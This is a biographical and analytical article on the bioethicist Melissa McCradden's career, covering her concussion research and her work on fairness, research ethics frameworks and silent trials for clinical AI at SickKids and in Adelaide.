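# Melissa McCradden's career in the ethics of healthcare AI, from SickKids to Adelaide

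## Training in neuroscience and bioethics, 2010 to 2019

Melissa McCradden is a Canadian-trained neuroscientist and bioethicist who works on how hospitals should test and use artificial intelligence (AI). From 2019 to 2024 she worked at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto, first as a bioethicist and later also as a director of AI in medicine. She then took up posts in Adelaide, South Australia. Her current University of Adelaide staff profile, *APrf Melissa McCradden*, lists her as AI director and deputy research director of the Women's and Children's Health Network (WCHN), the public health service that runs the Women's and Children's Hospital, and as a deputy director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML). Her best-known work concerns bias in medical AI, the ethical oversight of AI research, and the "silent trial", in which an AI tool runs on live patient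 data while the treating team does not see its outputs.

A hospital bioethicist advises staff, patients and managers on ethical questions in care, policy and research. McCradden has written about one such question, whether to continue treating a child with a severe brain injury. In an earlier staff profile, *Melissa McCradden*, SickKids describes her job there as consultation on clinical and organisational matters, teaching, policy work and research. A research ethics board (REB), called an institutional review board in the United States, has a narrower task and more power. Researchers need its approval before they can study people or their data.

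A machine learning (ML) model is a program that learns patterns from past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. For example, scientists at the University of Toronto and the Mayo Clinic trained a model on images of tumour tissue removed from more than 600 patients with meningioma, the most common primary brain tumour in adults. Some meningiomas return soon after surgery, while others never do. The model needs only a laptop and less than an hour, and could identify patients whose tumours are likely to return quickly and who may need earlier, more aggressive treatment, according to The Brain Tumour Charity's *AI tool could help tailor treatment for most common adult brain tumour*. The alternative is a genetic test that many hospitals do not have, according to ecancer's *Study shows AI can reveal brain tumour risks without costly genetic testing*.

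### Concussion research at McMaster

McCradden studied brain injury before she turned to the ethics of healthcare AI. She did her PhD in neuroscience at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, from 2010 to 2017, under the neurologist Michael Mazurek. Most people recover from a concussion within weeks, but some go on to have trouble with memory, mood or anxiety. In *The Neuropsychiatric Sequelae of Concussion*, McCradden (2017) examined how often young people develop these problems and whether a shortage of new brain cells might explain them.

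Mazurek's hypothesis rests largely on work with rodents. The hippocampus, which memory depends on, produces new neurons in adult animals. After an experimental head injury, the cells that would have become neurons mostly turn into glia, the brain's supporting cells. Rodents with few new neurons have difficulty telling similar places and objects apart. If people have the same difficulty, they may react to a harmless situation as if it were a similar, dangerous one, which would look like anxiety. A shortage of new neurons could then explain both the memory trouble and the change in mood.

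McCradden began with the records of 245 patients under 25 who had come to Mazurek's clinic with concussion symptoms. Of these, 77 (31%) had developed a new psychiatric problem. She excluded 20 who had been under another serious strain at the time, such as a death in the family, and analysed the remaining 57. In 43, the psychiatric problem appeared within a month of the injury, usually within a week. The other 14, nearly all university students, developed one after more than five months of lingering symptoms. Anxiety was the most common complaint in both groups, and in 65% of the 57 the psychiatric symptoms outlasted all the others.

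Because the onset was so quick in most cases, McCradden suggested that the injury itself can disturb the brain and produce psychiatric symptoms, and that the strain of a slow recovery is not the usual cause. The figures give this some support, but less than they first appear to, because her 43 rapid cases are 75% of the patients she analysed but only 56% of the 77 who had new problems. The study also had no uninjured comparison group, which the same chapter's review of earlier studies describes as essential, and a neurology clinic probably sees the harder cases, as she acknowledged.

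For the experimental part she needed a stand-in for neuron growth, since nobody had an accepted way to measure it in a living person. She chose the mnemonic similarity test, which the psychologists Brock Kirwan and Craig Stark had introduced in 2007. The participant first sees 128 pictures of everyday objects, for a second and a half each, and judges whether each belongs indoors or outdoors. A memory test follows, with 64 of the same pictures, 64 "lures" that closely resemble pictures from the first round, and 64 pictures of new objects. The participant calls each one old, similar or new. The key score is the share of lures the participant correctly calls similar, because this requires keeping two nearly identical memories apart.

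McCradden programmed the test, obtained approval from the Hamilton Health Sciences research ethics board and recruited 160 McMaster athletes between September 2014 and January 2016. The main comparisons used much smaller groups.

| Who took the test | Number of people | Lures correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes before, during and after a concussion | 14 | 61%, 44%, 73% |
| Concussed athletes; matched athletes without concussion | 17; 34 | 41%; 53% |
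| Athletes with concussion; with an orthopaedic injury; with no injury | 8; 8; 8 | 40%; 64%; 65% |
| Rugby players without concussion, before, during and after the season | 13 | 59%, 55%, 66% |
| Anxious athletes; matched athletes; active non-athletes | 34; 34; 31 | 44%; 61%; 59% |

The concussion result is the best supported of these, although each group had only eight people. The same athletes did worse while they had symptoms than after they recovered, and athletes with injuries elsewhere in the body showed no such loss.

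The rugby result is weaker. McCradden took it as evidence that repeated knocks impair memory even without a diagnosed concussion, but the only significant difference she reported was between the middle of the season and the rest period afterwards. The fall from the preseason score was about four points. She found no significant difference among athletes in high-contact sports, athletes in low-contact sports and active people who did not compete. Practice may also have raised the rugby players' later scores. She found no practice effect when she tested 27 people twice, a month apart, but the rugby players had taken the test at least four times by the end.

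Anxious athletes with no current concussion scored nearly as badly as concussed ones, and 9 of the 17 concussed athletes had significant anxiety problems. To account for this, McCradden matched the comparison athletes on anxiety as well as age, sex and sport, and concussion still made a difference. She also tried the test as a diagnostic tool. Combined with an anxiety score, it correctly classified 78% of athletes as concussed or not concussed. But the sample had two healthy athletes for every injured one, so answering "not concussed" every time would have been right about two thirds of the time.

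The memory test does not measure neuron growth. The case for a link is that depression, stress, heavy drinking and ageing are associated with fewer new neurons in rodents and poor scores on the test in people, while exercise is associated with more new neurons and better scores. McCradden called the test "at best, a proxy measure" and warned against reading too much into it. Her data show that concussion and anxiety are each associated with a particular kind of memory error, but whether a lack of new neurons causes that error remained a guess.

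### Neurosurgery and bioethics in Toronto

In 2017 McCradden moved to St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, part of Unity Health, for a postdoctoral fellowship in neurosurgery with the surgeon Michael Cusimano. The fellowship ended in 2019 according to her official SickKids profile, but in 2018 according to her University of Adelaide one. In 2017 she also began a master's degree in bioethics at the University of Toronto's Joint Centre for Bioethics, which she finished in 2020.

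Her early ethics papers were closely related to her thesis. She and Cusimano wrote about violence in sport, the limits of "natural" athletic performance, and how a change in sporting culture could support Rowan's Law, Ontario's legislation on concussion in youth sport. A 2019 article with Cusimano and the bioethicist James Anderson examined when death could be in the best interest of a child with a severe brain injury.

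An interview study in Cusimano's clinic, published in 2020, brought AI into this work. McCradden conceived it, and she and a research assistant, Ami Baba, carried out the interviews between August 2018 and February 2019. They spoke to 30 people: 18 patients with meningioma, 7 caregivers (relatives or friends who came to appointments) and 5 clinicians. One of the 19 patients they invited declined. No participant had formal experience with AI, so the team wrote three short hypothetical stories and asked people what they thought and how the characters might feel. The stories were about research on health records, a computer that decides who gets treatment, and the sale of patient data to a company. The interviews lasted 15 to 45 minutes.

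Most participants accepted that researchers could use health records without asking each patient, provided that the records no longer contained names or other identifying details and the hospital was open about what it was doing. Some who first insisted on consent changed their minds when the interviewer described an emergency such as a disease outbreak. Several felt a duty to contribute their own data but did not think everyone had to share theirs.

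They were much less willing to let a computer allocate treatment. In the story, the program predicted how likely each patient was to benefit and offered or withheld treatment accordingly. Few patients or caregivers accepted this. Some said that everyone deserves a chance, others that the evidence was too uncertain or that a prediction leaves out things that affect an individual's recovery. Four of the five clinicians also rejected it, saying that doctors have to make such decisions together with patients. The fifth compared it to the existing obligation not to offer treatment that is unlikely to work.

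Participants then learned in the story that the program had made a mistake and some patients had wrongly missed out. Many had expected this, and nearly all accepted that mistakes happen. They still wanted the hospital to tell the patients and make amends, with treatment, money or both. Most held the developers responsible, though a few blamed whoever had entered the data.

Participants objected most strongly to selling data. Most wanted an outright ban, and none of the clinicians would allow a sale even with identifying details removed. The minority who disagreed thought some loss of privacy was worthwhile if the product helped people. Patients and clinicians also differed on whether health data are special. All the clinicians thought so, while most patients and caregivers felt that smartphones had already taken away much of the privacy people once expected.

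McCradden and her colleagues called the study preliminary and noted that people from groups with reason to distrust medicine might answer differently. The patients all had the same disease and long experience of hospitals, and they answered questions about trusting hospitals while sitting in the clinic that treated them. Two of the five clinicians already worked with Cusimano. The stories were also deliberately vague about the technology, so it is hard to know what participants pictured when they heard "computer". A later interview study with brain cancer patients, caregivers and surgeons, *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, used a real model as its example and gave participants the model's accuracy.

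Later work has found similar concerns, at least about data. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a 2026 review of 25 interview and focus-group studies with a total of 528 patients, found the same worry about commercial use. Some of those patients would agree only to medical uses, and only if someone told them exactly what those uses were.

### The AI ethics fellowship

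In 2019 McCradden became the first postdoctoral fellow in the ethics of AI in healthcare at SickKids, a post the hospital funded jointly with the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Her supervisors were Randi Zlotnik Shaul, a bioethicist at SickKids, and Anna Goldenberg, a computer scientist who trained in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Goldenberg's lab develops machine learning models and puts them to use in healthcare, according to the Vector Institute's *Anna Goldenberg*.

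According to a short biography from the Innovation Fund Provincial Oversight Committee (IFPOC), McCradden's topics as a fellow included the research ethics of clinical AI projects, feminist approaches to bias in machine learning, public engagement, and "explainability", meaning whether people can learn why a model gave the answer it did. She wrote a 2019 paper with Goldenberg and two computer scientists, Sana Tonekaboni and Shalmali Joshi, about what clinicians want from such explanations.

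In *Project CANAIRI*, a University of Adelaide page about the international project she now leads on silent trials, McCradden traces her interest in these trials to the start of her postdoctoral fellowship with Goldenberg. She credits Goldenberg as the first to publicise their importance, and said the idea fascinated her because "there really is no equivalent to it in traditional research".

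## Bioethicist and AI director at SickKids, 2019 to 2024

McCradden stayed at SickKids as a bioethicist after her fellowship, from 2019 to 2024 according to the University of Adelaide. From 2022 to 2024 she was also the John and Melinda Thompson Director of AI in Medicine and an associate scientist in the hospital's research institute, where she ran her own research group.

The directorship was part of AI in Medicine for Kids (AIM), a SickKids programme that helped staff develop AI tools and bring them into care. According to SickKids, each team had previously designed, bought and run its own computing infrastructure for each project, and AIM set out to build a shared system. McCradden was AIM's "integration lead". According to SickKids' *Does AI really know best*, she advised the hospital on the responsible use of AI and led work on the ethical framework for bringing models into care.

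From 2020 to 2023 she was also a "status-only" assistant professor at the University of Toronto's Dalla Lana School of Public Health. People with this status normally receive no pay from the university and have a full-time job elsewhere, often at a hospital. They can teach, join research programmes and apply for grants, according to *Academic Appointments*, a page from the university's health policy institute, IHPME. The appointments run for one to three years, according to the Dalla Lana School's *Manual for Faculty Academic Appointment* (2025). The end dates of her bioethicist and assistant professor posts are uncertain, because a later SickKids profile still lists both while calling her the former AI director.

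### Collaborators in Toronto

Randi Zlotnik Shaul, who had co-supervised McCradden's fellowship, has a law degree and directed the hospital's Bioethics Department. The bioethicist James Anderson wrote with McCradden and Cusimano about children with brain injuries, and also co-wrote papers on AI with McCradden. McCradden, Zlotnik Shaul and Anderson all contributed to *The Development of Bioethics at The Hospital for Sick Children*, a history by Ritchie, Turner and colleagues.

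McCradden regularly wrote with Elizabeth Stephenson, a cardiologist at SickKids, and Mjaye Mazwi, who worked there in cardiac intensive care. In 2020 she wrote with Stephenson and Anderson about clinical research as a basis for the ethical use of AI. That year she also wrote with Mazwi, Anderson and the computer scientist Shalmali Joshi about the limits of algorithmic fairness methods, which measure or reduce differences in how a model treats groups of people.

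Joshi was at the Vector Institute when she and McCradden began working together. Anna Goldenberg, the fellowship's other supervisor, is a professor of computer science and of laboratory medicine at the University of Toronto, according to the Vector Institute. Goldenberg now co-leads the AI service at SickKids with Devin Singh, an emergency physician.

### From data access to clinical use

Members of the hospital's Children's Council, a group of young advisers, asked McCradden what standards SickKids had for AI and how it decided a tool was good enough to use. A mother asked, "How do I know that's safe for my kid?" McCradden opened a talk for the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, with these questions. In her slides, *Organizational ethics of AI integration in Health Institutions*, she answered them with a three-stage process.

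In the first stage, a team gets access to data and builds a model. The team has to ask whether the data suit the purpose and include the right range of patients. The REB reviews the plan for using the data, and a separate Data Trust Committee is also involved.

The second stage is a silent trial, which lets the researchers check the model's accuracy without affecting care. They also assess fairness, how much mental effort the tool would demand of staff, and whether it would fit into the electronic health record. A council of children and young people has a role at this stage too.

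Clinicians use the tool with patients only in the third stage, in a study that goes through the usual research ethics process. The researchers compare the results with those of existing care. McCradden also listed fair recruitment as a requirement, since a trial that leaves out some groups of patients cannot show whether the tool works for them.

SickKids reported in January 2024 that clinicians in a project on hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, had learned to predict a model's results after watching it at work and could reduce the number of invasive scans. This may be good for children if the model is right. But it matters who sees the outputs, because clinicians who have learned from a model no longer provide a clean comparison with care before AI.

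The slides describe a procedure but don't say how many tools completed it. Large-scale use came after McCradden's time as director. In March 2025, the hospital was preparing to switch on several models it had built itself, starting in the emergency department, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *SickKids gets ready to deploy their new AI apps developed in-house* (2025).

### What clinicians do with a prediction

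Even when a model passes these tests, a clinician must still decide whether to act on its output. Many computer scientists hoped that explanations would help, and had developed several ways to produce them. In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, including McCradden, asked ten doctors at SickKids what they would find useful.

Six of the doctors worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and half were still in residency training. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and centred on a hypothetical case. The intensive care doctors imagined an alarm for a cardiac arrest they had not expected, while the emergency doctors imagined a patient who looked well but whom the model had ranked as high risk.

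The doctors mainly wanted explanations so that they could justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They asked which measurements had driven the prediction, how the patient's condition had changed and how certain the prediction was. Another common kind of explanation shows the doctor similar past patients. The doctors had little use for this in an emergency, because two patients can have the same outcome for very different reasons and there is no time to study them.

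They did not expect the model to be perfect, but they wanted to know where it was likely to fail. Whether they kept using it would depend on how well it did with their own patients. Several worried that it would add to the many alarms they already had to answer. The researchers concluded that an explanation should help a doctor decide what to do next. Highlighting a patient's age, for example, is no help if the doctor would do the same at any age.

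Interviews like these are good for learning people's reasons, because the interviewer can ask what they mean, but they cannot show how common a view is. Even a random sample of ten doctors would have about a one in three chance of missing a view that one doctor in ten holds. The team instead chose doctors who were easy to reach and already familiar with machine learning, so colleagues with less interest in it may want something different.

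What people ask for also differs from what helps them. In a later study, published in 2025 after her move to Adelaide, McCradden led a team that gave clinicians a range of explanations and explored how they used them. The team interviewed 16 people between January 2021 and March 2022, mostly at SickKids: ten physicians, three nurses, two respiratory therapists and a machine learning specialist. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build a theory from the interviews as they go, then look for more participants who can test it.

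The case was a four-month-old baby called Siri, who had the genetic condition trisomy 18 and was just out of heart surgery. Participants had to decide whether to take out Siri's breathing tube. They first made a plan without AI. Then they learned that a simulated model gave a 60% chance that Siri would not need the tube again within 48 hours. Finally, they saw seven visual displays about the model and its prediction, two of which contradicted each other on how much trisomy 18 added to the risk.

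Many participants did not notice the contradiction. When the interviewer pointed it out, some assumed the model must know something they did not. Others used their medical knowledge to reject the wrong explanation, or began to doubt the model altogether. Experience and technical knowledge made no clear difference, although nearly all participants from cardiac intensive care found one of the displays odd.

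Most participants were curious about the explanations but did not base their decision on them. They most consistently wanted the model's past record with patients in their own unit. Although they found the prediction broadly reasonable, nearly all decided to leave the tube in because they thought they could do more to prepare Siri first. They also pointed out that a 60% chance means something different for a child whose care plan rules out putting the tube back.

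McCradden and her colleagues turned these answers into a guide with six areas for a clinician to consider:

- what medicine knows about the condition
- the circumstances of the patient, the family and the unit
- how the general medical knowledge applies to this patient
- how the developers built and tested the model
- whether the model uses the right clinical information
- how much of the patient's situation the model can take into account

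No area automatically outweighs the others, and the balance depends on the patient's best interests. Several participants discussing trisomy 18, for instance, worried that past doctors had been too pessimistic about disabled children and had withdrawn treatment early. A model trained on records of that care could make predictions that are too pessimistic in the same way, and an accurate explanation of how it reached them would not reveal the problem.

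Some people in the study trusted a wrong explanation, which is good reason to be careful with explanations. The study does not show that clinicians decide better without them, because every participant saw the same displays, with no comparison group. The researchers noted that SickKids has an unusually strong ethics culture in intensive care, and that nobody had yet tested whether the guide improves real decisions.

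### What the public and young people accept

Hospitals also need patient data to build these models, often from people who will never benefit from them. For *Conditionally positive* (2020), McCradden, Sarker and Paprica held six focus groups in October 2019 to find out how the public felt about this. The 41 participants were aged 25 to 65 and came from the Ontario cities of Sudbury and Mississauga. A professional moderator led the two-hour discussions while the researchers watched from behind a one-way mirror.

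Participants first talked about AI in general, and most were negative. They mentioned job losses, phones that listen to conversations, and the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. Then they considered three research projects: a genetic test for cancer, an app to help older people stay in their homes, and a large collection of laboratory results for other researchers to use. They wrote down their opinion of each project before discussing it, to make them less likely to copy one another.

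Most people found each project acceptable, and the cancer test was the most popular. They supported the projects on the condition that researchers protected their privacy and were open about how they used the data, and that humans made the final decisions. They mainly feared that someone would sell their data or use it for something else. They disagreed about whether researchers must ask for consent, but most wanted to know who was using their data and how.

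McCradden and her colleagues thought that people had learned something about AI from the realistic examples. This is plausible, and some participants said they had. But the examples were also attractive. The Vector Institute, which promotes AI research, paid for the study, helped write the scenarios and sent a representative to answer questions. Many participants also judged the projects by the benefits of a finished product, although the scenarios included a warning that the research might not produce one.

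Later research in Britain supports the main finding. Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026) also ran focus groups for *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, and found that support for data sharing depended on clear public benefit, strong safeguards and meaningful consent.

None of McCradden's participants in Ontario was under 25. In a 2021 Healthy Debate article, *Children must be heard as we envision AI’s role in health care*, McCradden, Zlotnik Shaul and research assistant Kelly Thai argued that this was a common gap. They wrote that adults who make rules for children without asking them may get the rules wrong, and that the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard. Even a child too young to consent to an injection can choose which arm to have it in.

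Their own study began that autumn, with McCradden as principal investigator. For *Perspectives of Youths on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Thai, Tsiandoulas and colleagues (2023) interviewed 28 people aged 10 to 17 who had received hospital care. Six were under 13. Ten had needed only urgent care, ten had a long-term condition, seven had several health problems, and one preferred not to answer. Each heard three stories about fictional patients in an interview of about an hour.

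The first story was about research on health records. All but one participant said researchers should ask the patient for permission. Canadian rules are less strict, since a research ethics board can waive consent for research on existing records that no longer identify anyone. Most adults in McCradden's earlier study of meningioma patients had accepted such research without individual consent. Age may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different stories and questions. Many of the young people were especially protective of mental health records, and they strongly disliked the idea of researchers using social media posts. Some added that posts would be poor evidence because people do not always tell the truth online.

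In the second story, a patient could join a trial of an AI system. Participants thought her wishes should count if they were reasonable, even if her parents disagreed. Most knew the trial might not help her, yet many recommended it because they thought it would. Researchers call this "therapeutic misconception". People who misunderstand the purpose of a trial in this way cannot give properly informed consent.

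The third story was about a doctor who used AI and made a mistake. Most participants could forgive a human error, but not a doctor who had relied on the computer without examining the patient. One 11-year-old called such a doctor "lazy". Participants liked the idea of AI as a second check and wanted the doctor to see the patient before deciding.

These young people had volunteered for a study about AI, and several had already learned about it at school or in clubs. They also had to speak English and have access to technology for the online interview. Their near agreement on consent is therefore a reason for further research, but we cannot use it to estimate what share of all children would say the same.

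The team then extended the project with a workshop and a survey of more than 300 people aged 10 to 17, which ended in 2024. MediaSmarts, a Canadian digital literacy organisation that worked with McCradden's group, reported in *Youth Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric Healthcare* that most attitudes were neutral to positive. Young people again wanted to know when a hospital was using AI and to have a real chance to refuse. Some worried that a leak of genetic data could expose their relatives too, according to MediaSmarts' *What to Know, What to Ask, What to Say* (2026).

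Studies elsewhere have found similar concerns. Participants in *Children and adolescents’ views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, a 2026 focus-group study, also wanted professionals to check the AI's findings. For *Youth Perspectives on Generative AI and Its Use in Health Care*, Schaaff, Bains and colleagues (2025) surveyed people aged 14 to 24 in the United States and reported that many were wary of using generative AI in healthcare.

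## Main arguments on fairness, research ethics and accountability

### Fairness

A model can learn the injustices of past care, as might happen if it were trained on the records of children with trisomy 18. Algorithmic fairness methods try to correct for this. In *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer*, a short conference paper from February 2020, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues argued that these corrections cannot make healthcare fair by themselves.

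Their main reason is that a correction assumes someone can measure how much bias has affected a group's health. Some differences between groups are biological, and a model should use them because they help it predict illness. Others come from prejudice or poor access to care. Several causes often combine, and it is hard to say which of them a fair model should take into account.

An invented example, not from the paper, shows the difficulty. A model checks two groups of 100 children for a disease. In both groups it catches 80% of the ill children and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones, so it treats the two groups equally by one common standard.

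| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the disease | 20 | 10 |
| Ill children the model flags | 16 | 8 |
| Healthy children the model flags | 8 | 9 |
| Alerts that are right | 16 of 24 (67%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

An alert is less likely to be correct for a child in the second group, even though the model's error rates are the same for both groups. The developers could make alerts equally reliable by cutting the second group's false alarms from nine to four. But then a healthy child in the first group would be more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the second (10% against 4%). As long as the disease is more common in one group and the model raises some false alarms, no adjustment can make all three percentages equal.

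Which version is fairer depends on facts outside the model. False alarms matter more if they lead to a painful test than if a doctor takes a second look. It also matters why the first group has twice as many cases. The disease may really be more common there, or doctors may have missed half the cases in the second group because those families struggle to get appointments. If doctors missed cases, the records and the percentages calculated from them are wrong.

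McCradden and her colleagues also worried that correcting a model's predictions could make them look equal while the causes of unequal care remain. Staff who believe the corrected model is objective may then stop looking for problems. The corrected predictions may also match real events less well, which would become clear only over time, too late to help a doctor who has to decide today.

The paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often corrections cause these problems. But leaving a model uncorrected can carry old biases into new decisions. McCradden and colleagues accepted that fairness methods are valuable for revealing inequalities, and they also wanted ethical analysis, starting when a team chooses what the model should predict.

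In 2023 McCradden and a larger group developed this into a guideline called JustEFAB, short for Justice, Equity, Fairness and Anti-Bias. It asks developers and hospitals to consider fairness throughout a model's life:

- During design, developers look for sources of bias and decide openly between competing values, such as catching more illness and avoiding false alarms.
- During the silent trial, the team checks how the model performs for different groups of current patients.
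- Once clinicians start using the tool in a study, the hospital examines its effect on the fairness of care.
- After that, the hospital continues to watch for new problems.

The later checks are useful because a good average can hide poor performance in a particular group. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) noted in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* that BoneXpert, a program that estimates the age of a child's bones, performs well overall but made more errors among girls living in India. Even these checks depend on rough labels. The "sex" in a patient's record may come from a health card, which is a poor guide to hormones, anatomy or experience of sexism.

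### Research ethics in three stages

In a 2020 comment in *Nature Medicine*, *Clinical research underlies ethical integration of healthcare artificial intelligence*, McCradden, Stephenson and Anderson argued that familiar concepts from research ethics could guide the introduction of AI tools into care. Hospitals would not have to invent a new system, because they already had committees and rules for testing treatments on people.

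*A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail the same three stages that McCradden described in her talk about SickKids. The protections at each stage depend on what could go wrong there.

In the first, exploratory stage, researchers work with existing records and nobody's care changes. The main risk is to privacy, so the framework relies on data governance, the rules about who may use which data and for what. The REB can often let researchers go ahead without asking each patient, because contacting thousands of former patients may be impossible and those who reply may differ from those who don't. US rules follow similar reasoning. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory, a programme that supports research in everyday care, a board can waive consent for identifiable health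 data if the risk is minimal and the study would not be practical otherwise. Some studies of data without identifying details need no board review.

The second stage is the silent trial, in which nobody acts on the predictions. The REB reviews this stage too, and it can again waive consent because the predictions cannot change a patient's treatment. Privacy is still a risk because the researchers are collecting new data.

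The third stage is prospective clinical evaluation. A wrong prediction can harm someone at this stage, so the study needs the usual review by a research ethics board. Consent requirements depend on the risk, and in the United States patients must give informed consent if the board thinks the risk is more than minimal.

In the framework, such a trial is justified by "equipoise", meaning that experts are genuinely uncertain whether patients will do better with the tool or without it. If they already knew that patients would do worse with the tool, it would be wrong to use it on anyone. A silent trial can help establish equipoise, because if a model fails on current patients, experts have no reason to think it might help.

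Good results in a silent trial do not guarantee that a tool will help patients, however, because doctors may ignore an accurate prediction or have no useful treatment to offer. In their 2023 paper, McCradden and colleagues cited a review in which two fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care.

### A silent trial on kidney scans

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), which McCradden co-wrote, described how this worked for the SickKids hydronephrosis model. Many infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, recover without treatment, but some need surgery because an obstruction keeps urine from draining. To identify those who do, doctors repeat ultrasounds every few months, often for years, and may order tests that involve radiation, needles and catheters. The model estimated the risk of obstruction from a single ultrasound,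 which could spare some children those tests and get others to surgery sooner.

The team had trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and tested it on a random fifth of the same collection. Its AUROC was 90%, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher risk than a randomly chosen unobstructed one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Doctors treated patients as usual while separate researchers put each new scan into the model and recorded its prediction. The researchers later checked which children had surgery. Keeping the predictions from the doctors protected both the children and the validity of the test. If surgeons had seen a high risk score and operated because of it, the model would have seemed right even when it was wrong.

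The model scored 50% on the 523 kidneys in this trial, no better than guessing. It flagged all of them as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

The researchers found three differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61. More of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% compared with 36%). The new images were PNG files, some of them unprocessed, while the old ones were JPEG files.

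Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney helped only a little. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the model again, the score rose to 84% without the extra information and 85% with it. In a second silent trial, on new patients, the two versions scored 92% and 91%. The file format was therefore by far the most important cause of the earlier, lower score. The first test could not have revealed this because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

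The team also compared groups by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. The model caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group. The share of unobstructed kidneys it recognised varied much more but stayed above 50%. Kwong and colleagues concluded that every group would benefit. They may be right, but children in the groups with more false alarms would benefit less, much as in the invented example above.

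The researchers also surveyed families, and 68% of the 44 people who answered supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others feared that AI would replace time with the doctor or felt they knew too little about it.

As the team acknowledged, the study was limited because it counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, a decision that depends partly on the surgeon and the family. The model may have learned to predict what SickKids surgeons do, so another hospital would need its own silent trial. The trial also could not show whether children would do better if doctors used the model, which is what the third stage is meant to test.

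### Objections to the framework

The journal published the 2022 framework with commentaries. In one of them, *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) praised the second and third stages but had doubts about the first. By their account, US rules require ethics review only for publicly funded research, while private companies pay for most of these tools' development, so a company could make its most important choices about a model before any ethics board saw it. Levi and colleagues also pointed out that the data governance on which the first stage depends is not yet standard practice.

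They also objected that review boards look for the wrong harms. Under US regulations, boards should consider risks to the people in a study but not the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. But research can also lead to harm for people who took no part in it. An insurer might use a model that predicts illness to refuse coverage, or a hospital might replace experts with a cheaper program designed only to assist them.

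Levi and colleagues offered a solution that they had tried at Stanford University. Researchers who want a grant from a large AI institute there must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science discusses the plan with them, and the university releases the money only when the process is complete. This gets researchers to think about the risks before they settle the design. But it doesn't apply to private companies that don't need the grant, so it leaves Levi and colleagues' first objection unanswered.

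Other commentators argued that existing rules do not adequately protect communities at higher risk from biased models, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *Ethics Core Members Pen Guest Editorial for AJOB Focus on Machine Learning* (2022). Anderson, McCradden and Stephenson (2022) answered the critics in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries*, which covers social harms, big technology companies and institutional accountability.

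Hospitals have some power over companies because they can refuse to use a product until it has passed a local silent trial and a clinical study. Refusing could protect their own patients even if nobody reviewed the product's early development, but it would do little about an insurer that uses the same model elsewhere.

The framework also needs ethics committees that can evaluate a model, and many are not ready to do so. *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health*, a 2024 paper, described US committees as under-prepared for new duties on data sharing and said that harms to whole groups may fall outside a committee's remit. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, a 2026 interview study of ethics committees in Tanzania, one official said that staff could check whether forms were complete but that "evaluating algorithmic fairness or bias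 is beyond our capacity". Such a committee could approve all three stages and miss a serious flaw.

Review boards now have more guidance, including the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research* (2025), which covers studies that involve AI. Its task force included review board managers and staff from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Even with this guidance, boards need members who understand the technology.

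### Accountability and the need for explanations

Even a well-tested model can do harm if people use it badly. In the 2023 framework, McCradden, Joshi, Anderson and Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that hospitals should judge a model together with the people, procedures and setting around it. They called this combination an "intervention ensemble", an idea London and others had developed for drugs. A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and for the right patients, so a trial tests all of these together. A model likewise needs suitable patients and staff who know what to do with its output. For example, Sepsis Watch, a warning system for a dangerous reaction to infection, depended heavily on nurses who persuaded care teams to respond to its warnings.

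The framework has six elements. Its main example is IDx-DR, an AI system that US regulators approved to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the back of the eye.

| What a hospital needs to know | The answer for IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| Who the tool is for and how it should help | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, who may get treatment sooner |
| What it does | Recommends either a specialist or a later scan |
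| How good it must be | Targets: catch over 75% of cases and clear over 77.5% of other patients. Results: 87% and 90% |
| Whether it works for different groups | No significant difference by race, ethnicity or sex |
| Where it works | In primary care, with a standard camera and staff who have had four hours of training |
| How to notice if it gets worse | No published plan that McCradden and her colleagues could find |

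The trial's accuracy figures are good, especially as earlier studies found that eye specialists caught only 33% to 73% of cases under similar conditions. But they apply to the trial's setting, where about 24% of patients had the condition and 73% of positive results were correct. If only 10% of a clinic's patients had it, about half of the same tool's positive results would be correct, and the clinic would need enough specialists to see all the healthy people it referred.

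The framework also illustrates why timing matters with a model for lung conditions that did much better on patients who already had a chest tube, which is a treatment for those conditions. The model was less accurate for patients whose doctors had not yet found the problem, when an early warning might have helped.

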